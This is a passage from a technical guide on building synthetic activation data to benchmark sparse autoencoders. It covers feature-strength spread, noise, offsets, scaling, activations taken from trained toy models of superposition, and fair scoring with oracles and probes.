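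where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal distribution. With μ = 4.5 and σ = 5, this gives 42.9, compared with 20.5 for σ = 0.5, and interference rises to √(34 × 42.9/768) = 1.38.

The last column of the next table is for a detector that reports a feature whenever its dot product exceeds a threshold. The threshold is 3.84 times the standard deviation of the interference, which allows about one false report per sample among 16,384 features if the interference is roughly normal.

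| Spread σ | Firings with strength zero | Interference | Firings weaker than twice the interference | Firings the reader finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0.95 | 0% | 78% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.04 | 11% | 59% |
| 5 | 18% | 1.38 | 36% | 44% |
| 10 | 33% | 2.07 | 49% | 37% |

A trained reader would do better than this one. But no reader can detect a firing of strength zero, and very weak firings are still hard to detect for any method that doesn't remove the interference.

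These figures probably understate the effect in SynthSAEBench. The benchmark multiplies a child feature's strength by its parent's strength divided by the parent's mean strength, so a wide spread compounds at each level of a tree. This produces more very weak and very strong firings than the table accounts for.

### The spread experiment in SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave all features the same spread and raised it from 0.5 to 10, training every SAE at an L0 of 25. At high spread, F1 and explained variance fell for every SAE design. The fall in F1 is consistent with the table above, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also attribute it to weak firings that are hard to distinguish from interference.

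The match between learned and true directions, measured by MCC, improved for every design. The paper's explanation is that high variance makes the directions more salient. The arithmetic supports this. At a spread of 5, the strongest 5% of firings exceed 12.7, about nine times the interference, while at a spread of 0.5 they exceed 5.3, less than six times the interference. A few samples where a feature dominates the activation can show its direction clearly, even if the SAE misses many of its weaker firings.

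The ranking of the designs also changed. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's published results for the standard benchmark, the SAE with an L1 penalty has the lowest MCC of the five designs at an L0 of 25. Its MCC is 0.60, compared with 0.79 for the Matryoshka SAE. At high spread, the L1 design had the highest MCC, and the paper does not explain why.

The fixed L0 may have hurt the other designs more. At a spread of 5, the number of features with non-zero strength falls by more than 18%, because a parent with strength zero also stops its children from firing. This makes the target of 25 too high. An L1 SAE might reach it with several tiny values that hardly affect the reconstruction, while a BatchTopK SAE has to use its largest values. Repeating the experiment with an L0 adjusted to the number of non-zero strengths would test this.

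L1 SAEs are the worst at finding directions in the standard configuration, but this result depends on feature strengths varying little. Nobody knows how much the strengths of a language model's true features vary.

### Whether a firing of strength zero counts as a firing

Rectification also creates a problem for the labels, because it can set a firing feature's strength to zero. If the feature is still labeled as firing, even a perfect detector misses 18% of labeled firings at a spread of 5, so its F1 cannot exceed 0.90. At a spread of 10, the limit is 0.81. Part of a measured fall in F1 could then come from the labels alone.

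Chanin and Garriga-Alonso define a feature in SynthSAEBench as firing when its initial indicator is 1, before rectification and before the hierarchy silences any children. The published scores show that the evaluation can't use this definition. To compensate for the hierarchy, the generator sets the indicators of many children to 1 in most samples, although these children rarely end up active. If the labels came from these indicators, recall for these features would be close to zero, and the Matryoshka SAE could not have reached its F1 of 0.88. The labels almost certainly come from the final strengths, so a feature with strength zero counts as not firing.

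A new generator can avoid the ambiguity by labelling a feature as active only if its final strength is above zero. Reporting recall separately for weak and strong firings, for example below and above three times the interference, also helps because an SAE that misses only weak firings has a different problem from one that misses strong ones.

To get a wide spread without zeros, a designer can use a shifted exponential with c_min = 0.77 and β = 4.23. It has the same mean and standard deviation as the rectified Gaussian at a spread of 5, and therefore the same interference. About 37% of its firings are weaker than twice the interference, almost the same share as before. Comparing the two distributions would show how much the zeros matter.

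### Differences between features

A feature's strength can vary from firing to firing, and mean strength can also differ between features. *Training SAEs on Synthetic Data*, Decode Research's documentation for the library behind SynthSAEBench, lists four options for the means: the same value for every feature, a linear change from the first feature to the last, an exponential change from first to last, or random draws from a folded normal distribution.

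A weak feature is at a similar disadvantage to a rare one. The training loss uses squared error, so a feature that fires half as strongly contributes a quarter as much to the loss, roughly the same as one that fires a quarter as often. By the earlier averaging calculation, it also takes four times as many firings to estimate the weaker feature's direction equally well. In one example in the documentation, the mean firing strengths rise exponentially from 0.1 to 10. If all features fired equally often, the strongest would contribute 10,000 times as much to the variance as the weakest, whereas the base frequencies in SynthSAEBench vary only 800-fold.

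In SynthSAEBench, the mean firing strengths fall only from 5 to 4, which changes a feature's contribution by a factor of about 1.6. But they fall in the same order as the frequencies, so the weakest features are also the rarest. A test with a wider range of means should assign them to features at random. Otherwise the designer can't tell whether an SAE missed a feature because it was weak or because it was rare.

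### How added noise compares with interference

The usual noise term is isotropic Gaussian noise, which adds an independent normal draw with standard deviation s to each of the D coordinates. The dot product of this noise with any direction of length 1 has variance s². Noise is independent of the features, so the variances add up, and the error of a plain reading is

√(kE[c²]/D + s²)

Designers usually describe noise by its signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the mean squared length of the clean activations with that of the noise. For random directions and no offset,

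SNR = kE[c²] / (Ds²)

and in decibels it is 10 log₁₀ of this ratio. An SNR of 10 dB means that the signal has ten times the power of the noise, and at 0 dB they are equal. Dividing both variances in the error formula by the interference variance gives a simpler version:

reading error = interference × √(1 + 1/SNR)

Noise therefore has to be as strong as the signal before it disturbs a plain reading as much as interference does. The table shows this for the example with 768 dimensions, 34 active features, a mean strength of 4.5 and a spread of 0.5.

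| SNR | Noise per coordinate, s | Error of a plain reading | Explained variance of the exact clean signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| no noise | 0 | 0.95 | 100% |
| 30 dB | 0.03 | 0.95 | 99.9% |
| 10 dB | 0.30 | 1.00 | 91% |
| 5 dB | 0.54 | 1.09 | 76% |
| 2 dB | 0.76 | 1.22 | 61% |
| 0 dB | 0.95 | 1.35 | 50% |

Noise increases the error of methods that remove interference more than it increases the error of the plain reading. If a method identifies the 34 active directions correctly and fits their strengths jointly, its error is zero without noise and about 0.31 at 10 dB. The same noise raises the plain reading's error only from 0.95 to 1.00. Adding noise therefore shrinks the advantage of methods such as per-sample sparse coding.

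Learning the directions is less sensitive to noise, because noise averages out over many samples, as interference does. The number of firings needed for a given cosine grows by a factor of 1 + 1/SNR, which is 10% more at 10 dB and 63% more at 2 dB. This again assumes that we know which samples contain the feature.

### Why noise limits explained variance

Interference is an error in reading the features, but it is not an error in the data. Every activation without noise is exactly the sum of its active features, so an SAE that finds the right directions and strengths reproduces it perfectly, however much the directions overlap. Isotropic noise is different because it is new in every sample and spreads over all dimensions. An SAE that returns the clean signal exactly leaves all the noise unexplained, and its explained variance is

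SNR / (1 + SNR)

This gives the last column of the table. At 5 dB, an explained variance of 76% would be excellent, but in a noiseless test it would mean that the SAE leaves about a quarter of the variance unexplained.

An SAE can exceed the limit somewhat by using its latents to fit noise. Fitting the strengths of 34 correct directions absorbs about 34/768, or 4%, of the noise power. The SAE can absorb more by activating spare latents that align with the noise, since the best of 4,096 random directions removes nearly 2% of the noise power. Explained variance well above the limit is therefore a warning sign.

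The direct check is to compare each reconstruction with both the clean and the noisy activation, since the generator computes both. *Multi-Dictionary Learning for Low Rank Sparse Coding* (2025) does this for dictionary-learning methods other than SAEs, at 30, 10, 5 and 2 dB. With many non-zero coefficients, the CMOD method fitted the noisy data better than the clean data. According to the paper, CMOD was probably using coefficients to fit noise, and the paper's own method, AODL, may have done better because its low-rank structure filters noise out.

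### How much noise published tests use

Dictionary learning researchers have long varied the noise in their tests. Aharon and colleagues tested K-SVD at signal-to-noise ratios of 10, 20 and 30 dB, as well as without noise. Recent SAE tests mostly leave noise out. SynthSAEBench, MAIS-O43, the Linear Representation Bench, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* and Choi and colleagues all generate data without a noise term, so noise did not cause the failures in these tests.

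An exception is *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators*, which evaluates SAEs on synthetic time series without noise and with a noise level of σ = 0.5. In a series of 1,000 points, noise at this level has a Euclidean norm of about 16, which could be negligible or overwhelming depending on the strength of the signal. Giving the SNR in decibels makes noise levels comparable between tests.

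With so little evidence from SAEs, a designer can't look up how much recovery to expect at a given SNR. It makes sense to start without noise and then repeat the test at 20, 10 and 5 dB with the same features and strengths.

### Noise with structure

Noise can be stronger in some directions than in others. If all of it lies in a few fixed directions, an SAE can learn those directions, and the noise then acts more like extra features that are always active.

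Suppose the example has an SNR of 10 dB, but its noise lies in only four directions. The total noise power is about 70, so each direction has a variance of about 17. A feature that fires in 40% of samples at a strength of about 4.5 has a variance of about 5. The SAE can reduce its loss far more by learning a noise direction than by learning this feature, even though no feature in SynthSAEBench fires more often. Since the noise is as often negative as positive, an SAE with non-negative latents would need two latents for each direction.

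The limit on explained variance then no longer applies, because a few latents can reproduce most of the noise. F1 also becomes misleading, because each noise latent counts as a detector of the planted feature it most resembles, and its low score pulls down the average. The designer should list the noise directions separately, leave latents that match them out of the average, and report how many latents were left out.

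### A constant offset

The constant offset β in SynthSAEBench has a length of only 0.5 and almost no effect. Strengths are never negative, so the features themselves already give the activations a non-zero mean, with a length of roughly

√(Σ(pᵢmᵢ)²)

for random directions, where pᵢ is the firing probability of feature i and mᵢ its mean strength. For SynthSAEBench this is about 5, ten times the planted offset. Both are small compared with the variation between samples, which has a typical length of about 28.

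*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* tests far larger offsets. Its generator has 100 features in 50 dimensions, with exactly 5 active in each sample, and puts the whole offset into one coordinate. The ratio of the mean's length to the variation's length ranges from about 1 to 50, compared with about 0.2 for SynthSAEBench. At a ratio of 50, the offset is about 157, while features have an average strength of 1.3 when they fire.

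An offset this large could leave many latents dead at the start of training. Suppose the SAE's own offset d starts at zero and its encoder directions are random. The planted offset then adds a constant with a typical size of 22 to each latent's input, and the features change that input by far less. A TopK SAE would activate nearly the same few latents in every sample, and the rest would never fire.

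Training can correct this by moving d towards the mean, but only slowly, because the Adam optimizer changes each coordinate by roughly the learning rate per step. At SynthSAEBench's recommended rate of 0.0003, moving one coordinate by 157 takes about 500,000 steps, more than twice as many as the benchmark's standard training. Unless the offset is what the designer wants to test, they should start d at the mean of the data or subtract the mean beforehand.

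This matters more for SAEs without an output offset, such as the one in MAIS-O43 and the Matching Pursuit SAEs in SynthSAEBench. They have to reproduce the data's mean with their latents, so a large mean would use up part of their L0 in every sample.

Explained variance, as defined earlier, subtracts the mean, so it gives no credit for reproducing the offset. A version that divides the error by the mean squared length would be useless here, because with a ratio of 50, always returning the mean activation would score 99.96%.

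### The overall scale

Multiplying all strengths, the noise and the offset by the same number doesn't change how hard the features are to identify, but it can change how well an SAE trains. The squared error grows with the square of the scale, while an L1 penalty grows in proportion to it, so when strengths become ten times larger, the penalty's coefficient must also be ten times larger to have the same effect.

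The penalties in MAIS-O43 are weak relative to the feature strengths. The largest coefficient, 0.01, lowers the value of a single isolated feature by 0.01, less than 1% of an average strength of 1.5. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso avoid this problem with a controller that adjusts the penalty during training until the SAE reaches its target L0.

Other settings also depend on scale. For JumpReLU SAEs, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso start every threshold at 1.0, which works well with strengths of 4 to 5. With strengths between 0 and 1, the same threshold could leave most latents inactive from the start.

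TopK has no penalty or threshold to adjust, so it has an advantage when a test's scale is badly chosen. On the Linear Representation Bench, with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, Tang and colleagues report that a TopK SAE recovered 85% of the features at a cosine of 0.95, while ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs recovered none. A mismatch between the penalty and the scale is one possible reason, but readers can't check this because the published settings omit the values of c_min and β.

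A simple remedy is to divide all activations by their root-mean-square length and multiply them by √D. If the feature directions are random and there is little noise or offset, the interference is then about 1, whatever the original scale. In the main example, the mean strength becomes 4.7, so it is about 4.7 times the interference. The same penalties and thresholds are also a reasonable starting point for different generators.

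## Taking activations from a trained toy model instead

A designer can get feature directions by training a small network to represent many sparse features in fewer dimensions, then use the network's hidden activations as test data. The designer still knows the true features, having generated the network's inputs from them. *Toy Models of Superposition* introduced the network on which most of this work builds.

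### The model and its training

Two letters change their meaning here. From now on x is the toy model's input, and W is the toy model's weight matrix rather than the SAE's decoder. The activation that the SAE receives is h. Training repeats four steps:

1. **Draw a sparse input.** The input x has N entries, one per feature. Each entry is zero with probability S and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1, so the firing probability is p = 1 − S.
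2. **Compress it.** The hidden state is h = Wx. W has D rows and N columns, with D smaller than N, and column Wᵢ is the direction in which the network stores feature i.
3. **Reconstruct the input.** The output is x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). The reading of feature i is the dot product of h with Wᵢ, plus an offset bᵢ, with negative results replaced by zero.
4. **Reduce the loss.** Training adjusts W and b to lower Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

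Importance represents how much a feature matters for the network's task. It affects which features the network stores but not the inputs, so it has no counterpart in the generating equation. Using the same matrix for compression and reconstruction makes it clear which direction belongs to which feature.

The ReLU at the output is essential for superposition. Without it, the best solution stores the D most important features in perpendicular directions and drops the rest, much like principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance.

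### Which features the network stores

When only feature i is active, with strength 1, the loss is

Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ)²

where the sum runs over the other features. The first term shrinks as the length of Wᵢ approaches 1, and the second counts false readings of the other features. Storing a feature is worthwhile if it lowers the first term by more than it adds in false readings. Samples with several active features add further errors, which become less common as features become sparser.

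The smallest case has two features in one dimension. Elhage and colleagues compare three solutions, whose average losses are easy to work out if both features fire independently with probability p:

| W | What the network stores | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | feature 1 only | I₂(p/3 − p²/4) |
| (0, 1) | feature 2 only | I₁(p/3 − p²/4) |
| (1, −1) | both, in opposite directions | (I₁ + I₂)p²/6 |

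If the network drops a feature, the best it can do is output that feature's average value, so the loss is the feature's variance. Storing two features in opposite directions causes errors only when both fire. With equal importance and p = 0.1, the pair's loss is about one-ninth of the loss from dropping a feature.

If I₁ = 1 and I₂ is at most 1, the opposite pair is best when

p < 4I₂ / (2 + 5I₂)

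The limit is 0.57 when the features are equally important and 0.16 when the second is a tenth as important as the first. Above the limit, the network should drop the second feature. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks across this range and found a similarly sharp boundary.

Larger models follow the same pattern. With five features of different importance in two dimensions, the network stored only the two most important when features were always active. When each feature was active with probability 0.2, it stored four features as two opposite pairs, and at 0.1 it stored all five as a pentagon. With 20 features in five dimensions, the less important features began to share dimensions first, while the most important kept their own until the inputs were very sparse.

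How often a feature fires also affects the geometry. Elhage and colleagues started with a pentagon of equally important features that each fired with probability 0.05, then varied the frequency of one. When that feature fired more often, the others moved away from it. When it fired about 2.5 times less often than the others, the best solution dropped it and stored the other four as two opposite pairs.

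### Why the hidden state is ordinary synthetic data

Written out, the hidden state is

h = Wx = Σ xᵢWᵢ

This is the generating equation given at the start, with no offset and no noise. The direction of feature i is Wᵢ/‖Wᵢ‖ and its coefficient is ‖Wᵢ‖xᵢ. The ReLU and the offset b influence how training shapes W, but neither enters h. Taking activations from the toy model is therefore the same as synthesizing them directly with a learned dictionary, and training changes only the directions and lengths.

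Theoretical work uses the same form. Shi and colleagues define the hidden vector as a weighted sum of feature directions, and *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) defines the SAE's input as a matrix multiplied by a sparse vector of true features. Both definitions apply whether the matrix is trained or random.

The designer can save W, discard the rest of the network and generate any number of new activations. The new inputs don't have to follow the training distribution. For example, the designer could train W with a firing probability of 0.05 and then test SAEs at 0.01 and 0.1 with the same directions.

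The equivalence no longer holds when the hidden layer has its own nonlinearity. Suppose h = ReLU(Wx), where W has columns W₁ = (1, −0.5) and W₂ = (−0.5, 1). At strength 1, feature 1 alone gives (1, 0) and feature 2 alone gives (0, 1). Together they give (0.5, 0.5) instead of (1, 1), so each feature's contribution depends on whether the other is active, and the data can't be described by a fixed list of directions with independent strengths.

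A ReLU in the hidden layer does not always have this effect. Elhage and colleagues found that if the layer has offsets, training makes them all positive, which keeps the neurons in the range where ReLU changes nothing. The activations are then a linear mixture plus a constant. This can't happen when the network has to compute something nonlinear. For example, in another experiment they trained a network to output the absolute values of its inputs, which range from −1 to 1. Its hidden layer handles the positive and negative sides of each input separately, so a designer would have to decide whether each input counts as one true feature or two.

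A simple check is to fit a linear map from x to h on generated samples. If the map explains all the variance in h, h is a linear mixture and the formulas for direct synthesis apply.

### The geometry that training produces

Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 toy models, each with 1,024 independent, equally important and equally frequent features and between 16 and 512 dimensions. In nearly all runs, the sum of the feature dimensionalities came close to its maximum, which is the model's number of dimensions. They prove that if the sum reaches this maximum exactly, the features divide into groups that occupy mutually perpendicular subspaces, and each group is a tight frame.

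The theorem gives only limited information about interference, because a single group can fill the whole space. Random directions can also come close to the maximum, as they do in SynthSAEBench. With 1,024 features, they would reach about 99% of it in 16 dimensions but only 67% in 512. A sum near the maximum is therefore good evidence of a special arrangement only in the larger models. A designer can see which features interfere from the matrix WᵀW, whose entries are the dot products between the columns of W.

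Correlated inputs change how the model arranges its features, though published results differ on how. In the small models of Elhage and colleagues, features that always fired together had perpendicular directions if there was room. With two sets of ten such features in ten dimensions, each set formed its own nearly perpendicular basis. If there was too little room, correlated features pointed in similar directions, and features that never fired together pointed in opposite directions.

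Side-by-side features can also merge completely. Elhage and colleagues stored three pairs of correlated features in two dimensions. At firing probabilities up to about 0.05, all six features had distinct directions, but between 0.25 and 0.5, the features in each pair shared one direction.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* why overlap between correlated features can be useful. Suppose two features always fire together with equal strength c, and both columns are 1/√2 in the same single dimension. The reading of feature 1 is then 0.5c from its own column plus 0.5c from its overlap with feature 2, which gives the correct value, c. The two columns have a total squared length of 1, whereas two perpendicular columns of length 1 would have a total of 2. Prieto and colleagues call this helpful overlap constructive interference, and argue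 that having few dimensions and using weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, both favour it.

They tested this on real text with a toy model called Bag-of-Words Superposition (BOWS). Each input lists which of 10,000 common words occur in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs from Wikipedia articles, so the text determines the frequencies and correlations. With 200 dimensions, related words formed clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay restored them. In a model with 1,000 dimensions, the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order.

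Features that fire together interfere less than random directions would if they are perpendicular, and more if they lie close together, as in BOWS. An SAE may easily merge features that lie close together. The arrangement depends on the correlations, the number of dimensions and the training settings, so using a trained dictionary does not by itself make a test easier or harder.

Some shapes found in real networks do not come from correlated features. Prieto and colleagues also studied a network trained on modular addition, where the inputs are uncorrelated but the embeddings still form a circle. The network represents the sine and cosine of an angle, so this circle consists of two continuous features, while the circle of months consists of twelve features that are each present or absent. A designer who copies a circle from a language model has to decide which kind to build into the synthetic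 data, because the SAE should recover different features in each case.

### What changes for an SAE test

**Some features are practically absent from the activations.** A dropped feature has a column of nearly zero length, so it adds almost nothing to h and no SAE could find it. But the column still has a direction, so a program that scales all columns to length 1 makes even a column of length 0.0001 look like a real feature.

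Including features that the toy model didn't store can inflate a score as well as lower it. Suppose a toy model stores 5 of 20 features in five perpendicular directions, and an SAE learns exactly those five. If the leftover directions of the other 15 features are random, their best cosine with any SAE latent averages 0.74. The score over all 20 features is then 0.80, although 15 of them are absent from the data.

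**Stored features have different lengths.** A column's length multiplies the feature's strength, and the length squared multiplies the feature's contribution to the variance. Lengths can exceed 1. If training gives a feature an offset of −0.2 to suppress false readings, its column needs a length of √1.2, or about 1.10, for the network to reproduce a strength of 1 exactly.

Constructive interference makes column lengths harder to interpret. In its purest form, the squared lengths of all columns add up to D. For 10,000 words in 800 dimensions, the average squared length would be 0.08, so a typical column would have a length of about 0.28 even though the network uses it.

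Prieto and colleagues' model, for example, reconstructs "Beatles" and the band members' surnames with an R² (the share of variance explained) above 0.5 in real text, but close to zero when the word is the only input. The model reconstructs these words largely from the words around them, so an SAE that misses the direction for "Beatles" has missed something that is barely present in h by itself.

**The toy model's feature directions depend on feature frequency and importance.** If a designer retrains the model with rarer features, the directions and lengths change along with the frequencies, so a drop in recovery could come from any of these changes. The designer can avoid this by saving the weight matrix W and changing only the inputs.

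**The learned arrangement of features varies from run to run.** Elhage and colleagues note that gradient descent has trouble moving between arrangements, so training often ends in a worse solution. With two hidden dimensions, they had to fit each model several times and keep the one with the lowest loss. For a small model with a ReLU hidden layer, they trained 1,000 copies of each version.

A flat loss curve doesn't guarantee that the dictionary is final, because features can jump from one arrangement to another late in training, with a sudden drop in the loss. Comparing WᵀW at two points far apart in training is a safer check. WᵀW is also useful for comparing seeds. If h is linear, rotating all columns of W together gives an equivalent network, so the W matrices from two seeds can look completely different even when their features overlap in exactly the same way.

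**Training a large toy model is feasible but takes more compute.** At the size of SynthSAEBench, W would have 12.6 million weights, and the network would use each of them twice per sample. An SAE with 4,096 latents has 6.3 million weights and uses each once. Training the toy model therefore takes up to four times as much arithmetic per sample as training the SAE. Fitting the toy model ten times on the benchmark's recommended number of samples could take as much compute as training forty SAEs. Once W is fixed, generating activations takes the same compute as direct synthesis.

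### Scoring an SAE fairly

The first step is to compute the length of every column. With independent, equally important features, most lengths are close to either 0 or 1, so a cut-off of 0.5 separates stored features from dropped ones. The designer should remove dropped features before matching latents to features, because otherwise a latent may be matched to a dropped feature instead of the correct one.

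Removing features also changes the true L0. With 64 features that each fire with probability 0.1, an average of 6.4 are active in x. If the network stores only 20 of them, an average of 2 are active in h, so the SAE's target L0 should be 2.

When lengths vary gradually, any cut-off is arbitrary, and weighting works better:

weighted recovery = Σ ‖Wᵢ‖² cosᵢ / Σ ‖Wᵢ‖²

where cosᵢ is the cosine between feature i and its matched latent. Suppose four features have lengths of 1, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.02 and cosines of 0.99, 0.95, 0.60 and 0.70. The plain average is 0.81 and the weighted one is 0.95. The weighted score correctly ignores the fourth feature, but it also nearly hides the poor match for the third. Reporting recovery separately for long, medium and short columns shows both.

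Merged features need a separate check because the length test doesn't catch them. When two correlated features share one direction, as in the constructive interference example, each column has a length of 0.71, well above the cut-off. An SAE can't learn two directions where the data contain only one, so the designer should count each pair of columns with a cosine close to 1 as a single feature and report the number of such pairs.

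Opposite pairs require signed cosines, as explained earlier, and they also limit recall. Suppose the two features in a pair fire independently, each with probability 0.1. The partner is also active in 10% of a feature's firings, and in half of those it is stronger, so the activation points in the partner's direction. A latent that responds only to its own feature's direction therefore has a recall of at most 95%.

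### Studies that trained SAEs on toy-model activations

*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) gives the most detailed example. The researchers wanted to know whether two networks can look dissimilar only because they store the same features in different arrangements. Their toy models had 64 features and 8, 16 or 32 hidden neurons. Each feature fired with probability 0.1, at a strength between 0 and 1, and the least important feature had about 11% of the weight of the most important. For each hidden layer size, they trained two toy models from different seeds on 10.24 million samples. They then trained a TopK SAE with 64 latents on each model's activations, using 80% of the samples.

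The two seeds produced clearly different arrangements. Longon and colleagues compared how the neurons of the two models combined the shared features, and almost every neuron's best match in the other model had a correlation below 0.5. This comparison is meaningful because their hidden layer has a ReLU, which ties the features to individual neurons. In a linear hidden layer, a rotation alone could produce correlations this low.

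For all six models, the SAE latents correlated better with the true feature values than the neurons did. This advantage grew with the number of neurons because larger models stored more features, and the SAEs did not recover features that the toy model had not stored. With 32 neurons, both toy models stored nearly all 64 features, and the similarity between their SAE latents was close to the maximum of 1. With 8 neurons, the two models looked less similar when compared by their latents than by their neurons. Longon and colleagues suspect this is because the two models shared too few features.

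The good result with 32 neurons is notable because an average of 6.4 active features is a lot for so few dimensions. The compressed-sensing estimate is about 37 dimensions for 64 features, although it assumes a linear mixture, and the ReLU in the hidden layer makes the mixture nonlinear. The scores compare activations and allow one latent to be the best match for several features, so they don't show how well the SAEs recovered the directions.

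An SAE benchmark would also need a different rule for counting a feature as stored. Longon and colleagues count a feature only if the product of its lengths in the two models is at least 1. Two columns of length 0.9 fail this test, although both models clearly contain the feature. The threshold, which they call somewhat arbitrary, suits their purpose of finding well-represented shared features.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses SAEs to recover a toy model's features in order to measure how much superposition a network has. Its SAEs have an L1 penalty and use the same matrix for the encoder and the decoder. Each latent therefore takes the dot product of the activation with its own direction, and only an offset and the ReLU can reduce the interference. This design is meant to keep each feature tied to one direction, even if reconstruction suffers.

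BOWS could become a more realistic test, and Prieto and colleagues suggest using it as an SAE benchmark in future work, but the current settings would probably make it extremely hard. The corpus has just over 100 million words and yields 1.8 million overlapping blocks, so a block contains roughly 1,100 words of running text and probably hundreds of different vocabulary words. With 200 active features out of 10,000, the yardstick gives about 1,800 dimensions, more than twice the 800 in one of their main models. In that model, 522 words passed a reconstruction threshold of 0.5 with a linear decoder, another 4,073 passed only with a nonlinear one, and more than half of the vocabulary apparently passed with neither. Shorter blocks would reduce the number of active features, k, and make the test more manageable.

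### Choosing between the two sources

| | Direct synthesis | Trained toy model |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The designer sets each property separately | Training links directions and lengths to frequency, importance and correlation |
| True features | All planted features are present at known strengths | The inputs are known, but some features may be missing, weak or merged |
| Scale | 16,384 features in the standard SynthSAEBench test, and about a million in speed tests | 1,024 features in the runs of Ivanov and colleagues, 10,000 words in BOWS |
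| Cost | Generation only, about 300,000 samples a second for SynthSAEBench | The same generation cost, plus one or more training runs |
| Geometry | Usually random, unrelated to which features fire together | Can reflect which features fire together |
| Later computation | None | The toy model's own output layer |

Direct synthesis is better for testing how one property, such as frequency or noise, affects an SAE. It is also better for ranking SAE designs, because every planted feature is present in the data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso criticise earlier synthetic experiments as too small, too unrealistic and too unstandardised to compare designs, and most toy models are at least too small.

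A trained toy model is useful for studying features whose directions overlap because the features are related. Features that often fire together are more likely to have similar directions in BOWS, but not in SynthSAEBench. Researchers have seen clusters like those in BOWS in language models. Random directions therefore leave out the main difficulty when testing whether an SAE can separate related features that a network has stored close together.

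The toy model also has an output layer, which allows a test that isn't possible with directly synthesized data. The designer can replace h with the SAE's reconstruction in ReLU(Wᵀh + b) and measure how much the toy model's loss increases. This shows whether the SAE's errors affect the information that the network uses.

It is still unclear how realistic the trained geometry is. Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that the regular shapes they found were at least partly a peculiarity of the toy model. BOWS reproduces clusters and circles like those in language models, but its network only reconstructs lists of words, and Prieto and colleagues describe it as intentionally simple.

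A designer who mainly wants related features to overlap may not need to train a model. The cluster formula from the discussion of feature directions can give similar directions to features that fire together, with a chosen cosine and known lengths. This reproduces one important property of the BOWS geometry while keeping the control that direct synthesis offers.

### An experiment that isolates the effect of training

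Because h is a linear mixture, a simple experiment can show whether trained directions matter to an SAE. It uses the same inputs x and the same column lengths with three dictionaries:

| Dictionary | Direction of feature i | What it keeps from training |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | its own column of W | the set of directions and which feature has which direction |
| Shuffled | the direction of another, randomly chosen column | the set of directions only |
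| Random | a new random direction | neither |

In all three sets of activations, the designer scales the direction of feature i to the length of Wᵢ. Before generating them, the designer should remove dropped features from x and treat merged features as one, since random directions would separate the merged features and make the comparison unfair. The designer then generates the three sets from the same samples of x and trains identical SAEs on each.

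Comparing trained and shuffled directions tests whether it matters which features overlap. Both dictionaries contain the same cosines, but shuffling breaks the connection between those cosines and the features' frequency, importance and correlation. If all features are independent and have the same frequency and length, shuffling should make no difference, so any gap shows how much scores vary by chance.

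Comparing shuffled directions with random ones measures the effect of the arrangement. In small models, part of this effect comes from lower total overlap, which can reduce interference by up to 29% for 64 features in 32 dimensions. To separate the effect of spacing from that of total overlap, a designer can add a fourth dictionary, made by using gradient descent to push random directions apart until their mean squared cosine matches the trained dictionary's.

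Random directions usually give h a non-zero mean, while the columns of a regular arrangement such as a pentagon largely cancel. Subtracting the mean from each data set removes this difference. If features are independent, the remaining variance is Σ‖Wᵢ‖²Var(xᵢ), which is the same for all three dictionaries. If they are correlated, the variance also depends on the directions, so each data set should be rescaled to the same root-mean-square length.

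Longon and colleagues instead compared trained SAEs with randomly initialised ones. This control shows that SAE training helps, but not whether the toy model's directions make the task easier or harder. Prieto and colleagues have not yet used BOWS to test SAEs. None of this work directly compares trained and random directions under matched conditions, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The experiment should include several toy models because each supplies only one trained dictionary. Training more SAEs on the same W makes the result for that dictionary more precise but doesn't show whether it holds for others. Five toy models, with three dictionaries for each and three SAE seeds per dictionary, require 45 SAE runs, a modest number at the sizes Longon and colleagues used.

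## Checking where the difficulty comes from

When an SAE misses most of the planted features, the data may be too hard for it, its width or sparsity may be wrong, or the score may be measuring something other than recovery. A designer can distinguish these explanations by running other methods on the same data, including some that should succeed and some that should fail.

### Methods that should succeed

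The simplest check tests the score itself and needs no training. Chanin built an oracle SAE for SynthSAEBench whose decoder holds the 4,096 highest-ranked true directions and whose encoder returns their true strengths. Its MCC and F1 are 1 by construction, so any sensible measure should rank it first. But 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the oracle on Spurious Correlation Removal, a common benchmark measure, so a low score on that measure is weak evidence about an SAE's quality.

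The oracle also gives a realistic target for explained variance. Its features account for about 74% of all firings, so it would explain only about three quarters of the variance. An SAE of the same width that explains much more probably has latents that don't match any single feature.

Supervised probes test whether the activations contain enough information to detect each feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained linear probes for SynthSAEBench's 4,096 most frequent features on 2 million activations, and chose each probe's threshold to maximize F1 on validation samples. The probes reached a mean F1 of 0.974 (mean precision 0.980, mean recall 0.968), compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. Interference therefore explains little of the SAE's shortfall, because linear probes can detect these features despite it.

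However, the two F1 values are not strictly comparable. The probes have a tuned cut-off, while an SAE latent counts as firing at any value above zero. The probes' average also covers a fixed list of features, while the SAE's average covers whichever features its latents match best. A designer can make the comparison fairer by tuning a cut-off for each latent and scoring both methods on the same features. If this closes most of the gap between the scores, the SAE's main problem was its cut-off.

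Both methods also need to be scored with the same metric. Chanin found that small probes on 16 SAE latents classified single features with over 99% accuracy for almost every trained SAE, although the SAEs' MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Those test sets contained equal numbers of positive and negative samples. If a feature fires in 1% of ordinary samples, a detector that is 99% accurate on both positive and negative samples will have an F1 of only 0.66, because half of its detections will be false.

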